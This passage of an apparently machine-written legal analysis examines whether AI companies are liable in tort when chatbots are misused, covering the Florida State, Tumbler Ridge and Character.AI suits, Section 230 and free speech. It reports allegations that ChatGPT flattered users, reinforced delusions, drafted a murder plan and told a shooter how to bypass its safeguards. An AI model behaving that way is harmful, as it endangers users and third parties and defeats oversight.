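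Taken alone, Section 19 could expose almost any seller to liability. Car dealers know that some buyers will drive drunk, and gun shops know that some of their guns will be used in crimes. Comment h warns against sending every such sale to a jury just because the misuse was foreseeable. A judge can end these cases early by ruling that an ordinary sale to an ordinary customer breaches no duty. A similar ruling for an AI company would hold that offering a general-purpose chatbot to the public is not careless, even though a few users will plan crimes with it. That ruling would not protect a company that left out an obvious safeguard or ignored signs that a particular user was dangerous.

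### Supplying the wrong person

The tort of negligent entrustment covers someone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In Florida's leading case, *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to help him with the federal form. He then shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, and left her quadriplegic. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows, or has reason to know, is drunk.

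"Reason to know" is a narrower standard than "should have known". It covers a seller who already has facts that would alarm a reasonable person, but it does not require sellers to look for such facts. K-Mart's clerk could observe the buyer in person.

Entrustment is one example of what the law professor Robert Rabin called "enabling torts" in a 1999 article of that name. In these cases, the defendant carelessly gave someone else the means or opportunity to commit the wrong. Leaving a key in a car's ignition can be an enabling tort, and so can leaving a bulldozer unlocked, as the builders did in *Richardson v. Ham*. Rabin's label is helpful because it draws attention to what the supplier did and how much that increased the danger, but it doesn't settle where liability should stop.

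In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that gunmakers had marketed and distributed their guns carelessly, so that many reached criminals. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty. It worried about the enormous number of possible plaintiffs and defendants, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the makers dealt with particular distributors they had reason to suspect. The court left open whether better evidence might justify a duty in another case.

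Entrustment is an awkward fit for AI services. Courts developed the tort for physical objects, and a shop can assess a customer only before handing the object over. OpenAI answers each ChatGPT message from its own servers and can stop at any time, like a car owner who rides along with the borrower and can take back the key. In principle, this control strengthens the case against OpenAI. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it never sees, and its employees may never read a given message. No court appears to have settled whether a company "has reason to know" something that only its software has processed.

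### Carelessness and knowing help

Some plaintiffs go further and accuse a company of aiding the crime. They generally have to show that the company knowingly gave the wrongdoer substantial help, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal antiterrorism statute because ISIS had used their services to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had not knowingly assisted the attack, although they knew in general that ISIS was using their services. The family said the companies should have done more to remove ISIS, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that even if the companies had a duty to remove such users, failing to do so would not have been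 knowing and substantial help.

*Taamneh* helps OpenAI against any claim that it aided a killer, but the comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT writes a new reply to each user, whereas Justice Thomas described companies that carried other people's posts and treated ISIS like everyone else. Writing a reply to someone who has just described a violent plan looks less passive than hosting his video, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the plan.

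In its own suit, the State of Florida also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In September, a federal judge returned the case to the state courts, a ruling about which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In *Garcia*, a different federal judge let a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies go forward (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Google allegedly knew the company and helped with its product, so that claim was much easier to support than one about aiding a single stranger among millions of users.

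The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gunmakers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through the same distribution system. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided unlawful sales. Mexico had not identified particular criminal transactions that the makers had assisted, and indifference to crime is different from trying to make it succeed. Mexico also complained of pistols whose names and decoration would appeal to cartel members, but Kagan answered that law-abiding buyers might like them too.

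Neither decision sets the standard for an ordinary negligence claim. The family in *Taamneh* sued under a statute that requires knowing help. Mexico had to allege something similar because of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 statute that blocks most suits against gunmakers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. Mexico tried to use the act's exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. The act's other exceptions include one for negligent entrustment by a seller.

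The statute's exception for design defects is further limited because a deliberate criminal shooting counts as the sole proximate cause. Congress thus replaced the flexible approach of Section 34 with a fixed rule for guns. AI companies have no equivalent, though they may have some protection under Section 230, which the next section covers. A gunmaker's victory under the statute is therefore of little use in deciding whether an AI company was careless. *Hamilton*, decided before the statute, is a better precedent for the defence.

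The statute doesn't stop every suit. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the rifle's maker. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected their entrustment claim but let them sue over advertising that allegedly promoted the rifle for offensive, military-style attacks. A company can therefore be sued for encouraging misuse even where the law protects its ordinary sales.

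### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI separately in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

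Joshi alleges that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about guns, busy times on campus and what would attract national attention. She also alleges that it flattered him, reinforced his beliefs and failed to send the conversations to a human reviewer, according to News4JAX (2026). Her claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). If that is right, OpenAI has a stronger argument that ChatGPT was not a factual cause of the attack, because the gunman might have learned the same things from a search engine or a campus map and carried out the same attack. The reply helps less against the allegation that ChatGPT reinforced his beliefs,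 which a map would not have done.

The answers also look different together than they do one at a time. Many students might innocently ask when the union is busy, and refusing to tell them would make a chatbot annoying and no safer. But if the same question followed a conversation about guns and mass shootings, the chatbot could reasonably treat it differently. A safeguard based on the whole conversation would refuse fewer innocent requests than a ban on the question itself, so it would do better under the risk-utility test. Joshi would still have to show that OpenAI could build a safeguard that worked and that it would probably have made a difference.

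In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a widow's suit over a shooting. According to Law360, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. In October, the widow told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No judge appears to have ruled on the request yet.

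OpenAI's argument about knowledge is a good answer to an entrustment claim, which requires facts about a particular user. That claim looks weak unless the plaintiff can show that someone at OpenAI had seen the chats, or persuade the court that automatic processing is enough. The argument is a poorer answer to a design claim, because a design has to deal with foreseeable users as a group. OpenAI did not need to know of Ikner to foresee that somebody would discuss a planned attack with ChatGPT.

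The argument about warnings combines two separate duties, one to warn users and one to report them. In a product case, a maker's duty to warn mostly means telling users about hidden dangers, and a warning to a man planning a massacre would be useless. Joshi also argues that ChatGPT should have had guardrails that would alert somebody when police might need to investigate. She presents their absence as a design flaw, but their purpose would be to report a user. A court that is reluctant to impose a duty to report probably won't allow one just because the plaintiff calls it a design feature.

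### What OpenAI allegedly knew about each user

In the Connecticut case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his paranoid belief that she was spying on him. One resulting suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, began that December. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that negligence claims of this kind will depend on causation and the detailed facts. Soelberg's case is mainly about the chatbot's agreeable design, and the alleged wrong doesn't depend on whether any employee knew about him.

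The newest suit, from November 2026, involves a woman in North Carolina. ChatGPT allegedly fed her delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the main accusation is that OpenAI put engagement before safety, which is again a complaint about design. If ChatGPT did write such a plan, OpenAI can hardly reuse its Florida defence that the answers were ordinary facts, because she could not have looked up a plan made for her.

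In the British Columbia case, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026, then killed six people at a school and herself. OpenAI employees had allegedly identified her as dangerous months earlier. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had already banned her account over her conversations with ChatGPT, but she opened another.

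An automatic system had allegedly flagged the first account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public (2026)). According to the complaints described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's investigations team then concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police. The families allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political matters, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police but did not (Fortune, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026)). It says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

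| Case | Alleged part played by ChatGPT | What OpenAI allegedly knew about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State University | Answered questions and reinforced the user's beliefs | It had the chats, but nobody reviewed them |
| Connecticut | Endorsed paranoid beliefs | The suit is mainly about risks of the model in general |
| North Carolina | Fed delusions and wrote a plan to kill | Unclear |
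| Tumbler Ridge | Played a crucial role in the events | Staff had read the chats, seen a credible threat and banned the account |

These differences matter a great deal to an entrustment claim but very little to a design claim. If the Tumbler Ridge allegations are true, OpenAI had more information about Van Rootselaar than most gun shops have about a buyer, and it would struggle to argue that she seemed harmless, because it had banned her. But OpenAI stopped serving the account it knew about, so an entrustment claim would have to concern the second account, and the families would need to show that OpenAI had reason to connect the two. A more natural claim is that OpenAI made it too easy for a banned user to return, which resembles the complaint in *Benavides* that Tesla let a driver who had been locked out of Autopilot turn it straight back on.

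The families also say OpenAI should have called the police. British Columbia's government, which sued in September, claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

OpenAI wants the families' claims tried in British Columbia, citing the role of local police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That list suggests whom it might blame. A federal judge has refused to keep the shooter's chats secret and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to anyone, but the chats could also help the design claims. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s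 ChatGPT logs secret* mentions an earlier report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards.

### Designing safely and reporting dangerous people

A duty to design ChatGPT carefully covers the product's behavior, so OpenAI could satisfy it by making the model refuse, end a conversation or stop agreeing with a delusion, without telling anyone who the user was. A duty to report would require OpenAI to tell others about a dangerous person, even if ChatGPT had done nothing to make that person more dangerous.

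American law is much more cautious about duties to report because, under the principle in *Weirum*, people normally need not protect others from dangers they did not create. If a man wrote his plans for a murder in an online word processor, the software company would probably owe the victim nothing, even if an employee happened to read them. But if ChatGPT's replies strengthened a user's resolve or improved his plan, OpenAI contributed to the danger and its ordinary duty of care applies. Reasonable care might then include calling the police, so a plaintiff who can prove that the replies made the attack more likely has less need to establish a separate duty to report.

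A plaintiff who can't prove that will probably rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

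The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude by the standards of the profession, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or telling the police. The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The court did not impose the same duty on the campus police, who had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana.

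*Tarasoff* is hard to apply to OpenAI. A therapist is trained to assess patients and meets them in person, while OpenAI has a text record and may not know who wrote it. But people tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and the record is exact. OpenAI also employs staff to assess threats. Families can argue that the company took on a protective role and had to perform it carefully, although courts usually require proof that a careless effort increased the danger or that somebody relied on it.

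A claim may also fail because the threat was too broad. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day of his release. A claim over a general threat against a school might fail in California for the same reason, although a company could notify the police without knowing which pupil was in danger.

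The outcome could also depend on which law applies. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991, though Florida's legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia, the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose a man's plan to attack women in one part of Vancouver, even though the man had named no victim. The Court considered whether the danger was to an identifiable person or group, how serious it was and whether it was imminent. But it ruled only on whether the psychiatrist could break confidence, and left open whether there is a duty to do so.

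OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the Raines. The word "imminent" may explain what happened in June 2025. The team allegedly concluded that the threat was credible, and the attack came about eight months later. Requiring imminence makes sense when a company is deciding whether to send armed officers to a house that night, but it makes less sense as a reason to do nothing for eight months about a threat that trained staff took seriously.

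OpenAI also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The concern is real, even if it sounds self-serving in view of what happened. Police visits to people in a mental-health crisis sometimes end badly. Novelists, worried parents and people with intrusive thoughts also write about violence. Users who expect a chatbot to report them may stop telling it about violent thoughts, including users it could have steered towards help. Critics of *Tarasoff* raised a similar concern about patients and their therapists.

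Mass violence is so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 100 of them will commit serious violence in the next year. Its automatic system correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct.

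Trained reviewers could improve this greatly. If they dismissed 99% of the harmless people and kept 80% of the dangerous ones, they would send the police 72 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one referral in 15 would be correct. If the police then stopped a quarter of the 72, the system would prevent 18 attacks and cause about 1,000 mistaken visits, or 56 for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that for school shootings, but fewer would if the visits were frightening or if the police rarely stopped anyone, as in *Tarasoff*, where Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff after the police had talked to him.

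These numbers weaken the case for making companies report every automatic flag. They are a much weaker objection to a duty that begins once a reviewer has read the chats and found a credible threat to real people, as allegedly happened before Tumbler Ridge. Such a duty would involve far fewer referrals and no extra surveillance.

But it would give companies a reason not to employ reviewers. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that the threat of tort liability in general discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A court could reduce that incentive by holding companies responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have found, but that would bring back the surveillance and false alarms. A duty to design safely avoids much of this problem, because a chatbot that helps someone plan a murder can be defective whether or not anyone at the company reads the conversation.

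## Are AI systems products, and do free speech or Section 230 block these claims?

Product liability law applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is a product, and courts disagree on whether software is one. If a court decides that it is, the company can still argue that Section 230 protects it from claims over other people's content, or that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. Any of these defences could end a lawsuit before a jury hears about safer designs. Section 230 and the First Amendment are hard to combine, though, because if the chatbot's words are the company's own, the company has a stronger free speech defence but Section 230 probably doesn't cover them.

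### A book about mushrooms

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went picking using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they found and became critically ill. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, claiming the book gave misleading advice on recognising the deadliest species.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. Judge Joseph Sneed wrote that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. The Restatement's examples of products, such as tyres and insecticides, are all physical objects. Sneed also worried that authors facing strict liability might stop writing about how to cut trees or keep bees. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule for how-to books about dangerous activities, but he thought that line would be too hard to draw.

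The plaintiffs' better argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, even though a chart is also just information on paper. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software might also be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". That remark isn't binding, because he did not need it to decide the case, but it helps people who sue over software.

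AI systems can resemble both the compass and the book. Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks an app whether it is safe to eat. An app that compares the photo with a database and shows a green tick works much like a chart. A chatbot that replies with three paragraphs about gills and spores is more like the encyclopedia. The user wants the same thing from both, and a wrong answer from either would make them just as ill, so it would be strange for strict liability to cover only the first app.

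The Ninth Circuit also rejected a negligence claim against Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the book, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. An AI company has a weaker defense, since its own system, not an outside author, composes the answer. The court also found publishing a book unlike the radio contest in *Weirum*, where the station kept urging teenagers on. A chatbot that urges a user to do something dangerous is more like the station than Putnam was.

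### Judging an app feature by feature

Courts have applied similar reasoning to films and video games. Apps are harder to classify because they perform tasks as well as convey ideas. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a Lyft driver who was allegedly looking at the app. A California judge decided in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service. The same year, the federal judge in the social media litigation considered each function separately and compared some to physical goods.

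Judge Conway relied on several of these rulings in *Garcia*, the suit against Character Technologies over a boy's suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, complained about what the chatbots wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or give them ways to report problems. She alleged that the company had programmed its characters to behave like people, including by stuttering and showing the dots that appear while somebody types.

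The May 2025 order let the product claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, but not from its ideas or expressions. Conway acknowledged that the conversations themselves may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning is generous to plaintiffs, since every conversation with a chatbot is possible only because of its design. A court that applied it literally could no longer separate claims about defects from claims about expression.

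Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, and her order has no ruling on Section 230. On free speech, she wrote only that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE urged her to let an appeals court consider the speech question immediately. No appeals court ruled on it in *Garcia*, because the parties settled. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits.

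OpenAI, which describes ChatGPT as a service, can therefore still argue that *Garcia* was wrong. If a court agreed, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims would not, because negligence does not require a product.

### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, so one piece of content can have two providers. If a user makes a fake nude with other software and posts it on X, X has a strong Section 230 defence against a claim for publishing it. But if Grok makes the picture, xAI looks like at least one of its creators.

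The best-known test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a Ninth Circuit case about a website for finding flatmates. The site made users choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and children, then used those answers to match users with each other, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the menus, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged illegality. Section 230 did protect a blank box for extra comments, because the site simply displayed what people typed there.

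AI companies can argue that a prompt box is blank and that the user is the real author. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* quotes a popular version of this argument from one of Musk's online supporters, who wrote that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". But a pen adds nothing to what its owner writes. When a user asked Grok to undress a woman, he supplied her photograph and a short request, and xAI's system generated the body, which was the part that made the picture harmful.

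The closest ruling, in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, concerns advertising. Investors said they lost money in a penny-stock fraud they found through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Scammers allegedly gave Meta's AI advertising tool a basic message promising huge returns, and the tool generated more text and images to go with it. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) quotes the March 2026 ruling by Judge Richard Seeborg, who accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' "inspiration". He nonetheless held that the language was "still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not end the case.

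On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent advertisements. The scammers alone had used the plaintiffs' likenesses and invented their endorsements, and Meta's tools had only distributed the advertisements. As Seeborg read the statute, Meta could be liable for helping to write an advertisement but not for showing it to more people.

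The prompt argument is stronger when the user dictates the output. Someone who tells a chatbot to repeat a libel word for word is plainly the libel's author. Character.AI's custom characters are a closer case, because a user writes each character's name, description and definition and can share the character with others. Garcia alleged that the characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

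Companies could also argue that a model's answers derive from its training data, which other people wrote. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a law-firm commentary, finds this hard to sustain when the model writes new text instead of reproducing someone else's. A novelist who learned by reading other novels is still the author of her own. The companies' argument is stronger for AI summaries of search results, which may closely follow the pages they link to.

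Google's AI Overviews falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich treated these summaries as Google's own content because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, and it temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. The court was not applying Section 230, but an American judge would face much the same question of who authored the summary.

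No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August client alert, still called how it applies to the output of recent generative AI products an issue of first impression. A federal judge held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts, but moderating a post is different from writing one. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) suggested that the Tennessee girls' case might raise the issue.

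During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI output, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seemed to distance his industry from the statute at a Senate hearing that May. Neither remark has legal force, but Boies Schiller Flexner observes that Section 230 has not been central to the injury suits against AI companies so far, which suggests that the companies' lawyers don't expect it to help much.

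*Bouck* also shows that an argument that overcomes Section 230 can expose a claim to another defence. The investors got past Section 230 by saying that Meta helped create the false statements, but that made their claim one about lies that led people to buy shares. A federal securities statute barred them from bringing such a claim under state law, and Seeborg dismissed the case in June 2026. Someone suing a chatbot company has a similar problem, because emphasising that the company's own system wrote the harmful words makes her claim sound more like one about speech.

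### When the claim is about speech

The First Amendment restrains only the government, but it matters in private lawsuits because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. FIRE says the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. According to the ABA Journal, Character Technologies compared *Garcia* with an unsuccessful 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, whose song "Suicide Solution" a boy had listened to before killing himself.

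The protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession in the Florida State University case, where it says ChatGPT gave factual information that was widely available. Holding a company liable for providing accurate information would raise much the same concern as holding a publisher liable for a book.

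In *Garcia*, Conway doubted whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case in which the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about what to display can be protected expression. Barrett wondered whether that is still true if the company leaves those choices to an AI model, since no person may have decided what to express. Conway thought Character.AI's output seemed closer to that situation than to an algorithm carrying out a person's decision to exclude a message. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games, but she thought they had not explained what the two had in common.

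She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, which makes her doubt harder to defend. If readers have rights of their own, it should matter less whether a machine meant anything by its words. And if a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, almost everyone would agree that the ban raised a free speech issue. FIRE calls her analysis cursory. A plaintiff would probably be wiser to accept that the output may be speech and base the case on other grounds.

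### The social media verdict

The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* took that approach. K.G.M., now 20, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that the addiction damaged her mental health. She blamed design features, including autoplay and infinite scroll.

In *P.F. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta objected that infinite scroll only led the plaintiff to watch videos other people had made. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court sent the case to trial that November, reasoning that Section 230 does not protect a company just because the injury would not have happened without someone else's content. She also rejected the comparison between Meta's design features and an editor choosing articles, because the features allegedly affected users regardless of what they were watching.

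The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million. Meta then asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected to win on appeal (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)).

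Meta's objection has some force, since nobody would scroll for hours through an empty feed. But a feature can make people use something more than is good for them even if they came for something else. A casino's lack of clocks can keep gamblers there longer, though it would keep nobody there without the gambling. The verdict was for negligence, so it does not establish that Instagram is a product.

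Other judges have rejected claims that plaintiffs described as design claims. In December 2025, Judge Virginia DeMarchi of the federal court in northern California dismissed a suit alleging that TikTok and YouTube had defective tools for reporting harmful videos. The companies had left up videos the plaintiffs had reported. According to King & Spalding (2025), which represented TikTok, DeMarchi found that the plaintiffs were really objecting to decisions about content, which Section 230 and the First Amendment largely protected. A reporting button that did not work would have been a better example of a design defect.

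The federal judge handling the school districts' suits took a position between these two. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024), she let most of their negligence claims proceed but called Section 230 and the First Amendment "a fairly significant limitation" on what the districts could argue.

### Why language makes the line harder to draw

Kuhl's approach suggests a simple test, which is whether a feature could cause the harm whatever the messages said. For a chatbot, the answer depends on the complaint:

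| Alleged defect | Does the claim depend on what the chatbot wrote? |
|---|---|
| The app does not check users' ages | No |
| A banned user can immediately open a new account | No |
| The chatbot imitates human speech and typing | Partly |
| It agrees with whatever the user believes | Mostly |
| It gave a suicidal user information about methods | Yes |

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in Instagram, whose scrolling works the same way whatever the videos show. A chatbot's manner is part of what it writes. When a character in *Garcia* wrote "Uhm", the company could call that expression, while Garcia called it a design choice that made her son think he was talking to a person. Both descriptions are accurate. GPT-4o's alleged flattery in *Raine* can also be described both ways. OpenAI could train a model to agree with people less often without favouring any opinion,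 but a jury would have to read the conversations to see what harm the flattery did.

R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* makes the strongest case against relying on the word "design". Almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision, such as how it was trained or how its memory works, so a plaintiff could call any objectionable sentence a design defect. The think tank fears that companies would respond by making their models avoid controversial subjects. It would allow claims over defects that create a danger regardless of the message, and over false promises of safety.

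That is a sensible limit for ordinary conversation, but it would exclude some of the most serious allegations, such as that a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager information about methods. It may help to consider what a company would have to change if it lost. Adding an age check would leave ChatGPT free to write anything to an adult, but making it stop discussing suicide methods would restrict what it may write, so a court should require a better reason. Preventing the death of someone who has just described a plan to kill himself is a very good reason. *Hit Man* shows that courts sometimes allow liability even for words.

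By this measure, the clothing filter proposed for Grok restricts expression because it blocks pictures according to what they show, and xAI will surely say so. The free speech defence is weakest in the minors' case, because the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material, and several appeals courts have treated altered photographs of real children in the same way. For adults, some state high courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent, but the law on fakes is less developed. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on undressing tools may produce an early answer. The company lost its first attempt to block the law, but the judge has not yet ruled on its constitutional claims.

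### Which rulings other courts must follow

Most of these decisions, including *Garcia*, *Bouck*, *Suddeth* and *K.G.M.*, come from trial courts, so other judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. A federal judge hearing the Florida State University suit is not bound by *Garcia*, even though that ruling came from another federal court in Florida.

The Ninth Circuit decided *Winter* and *Lemmon*, the Snapchat case, so both bind federal trial courts in California, including the one hearing the Grok class action, but they do not bind the California state judge overseeing *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI. An appeal in *K.G.M.* might matter more there, since a published decision by California's Court of Appeal would bind state trial judges throughout California.

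Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that it did not protect TikTok for recommending a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child. The court reasoned that if a platform's choices about what to display are its own expression, as *Moody* suggests, they can't also be someone else's content. That decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. An AI company sued there would struggle to argue both that a chatbot's answer is the company's own protected speech and that somebody else provided it.

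On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit unanimously held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses a Section 230 argument early must normally wait until the end of the case to appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the statute was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...*, warns that the ruling will hurt small services as well as large ones.

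Trial judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, as DeMarchi did. But a company that loses at that stage must now hand over documents and prepare for trial before an appeals court considers Section 230. Many will prefer to settle, as Google and Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, and each settlement removes a chance for an appeals court to decide whether these defences cover AI.

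## What do statutes say about foreseeable misuse of AI?

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's main statute on AI, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems (Article 3(13), reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*). Forbidding a predictable use in the terms of use doesn't exclude it from this definition. But the Act attaches duties to foreseeable misuse mainly for a limited list of high-risk systems.

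The neighbouring definition of "intended purpose" covers the use a provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales materials. So the company selling the imaginary image editor could not define the editor's purpose through its terms alone, because the word "unrestricted" in its advertisement would also count. In an American court, the advertisement would only be evidence for a jury to weigh.

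The law firm White & Case complains in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the Act either leaves core concepts such as reasonably foreseeable misuse undefined or defines them in ways that raise as many questions as they answer. The criticism seems fair, because Article 3(13) explains foreseeable misuse by referring to foreseeable behaviour, and American courts have argued for sixty years about which behaviour is foreseeable.

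### Duties for high-risk systems

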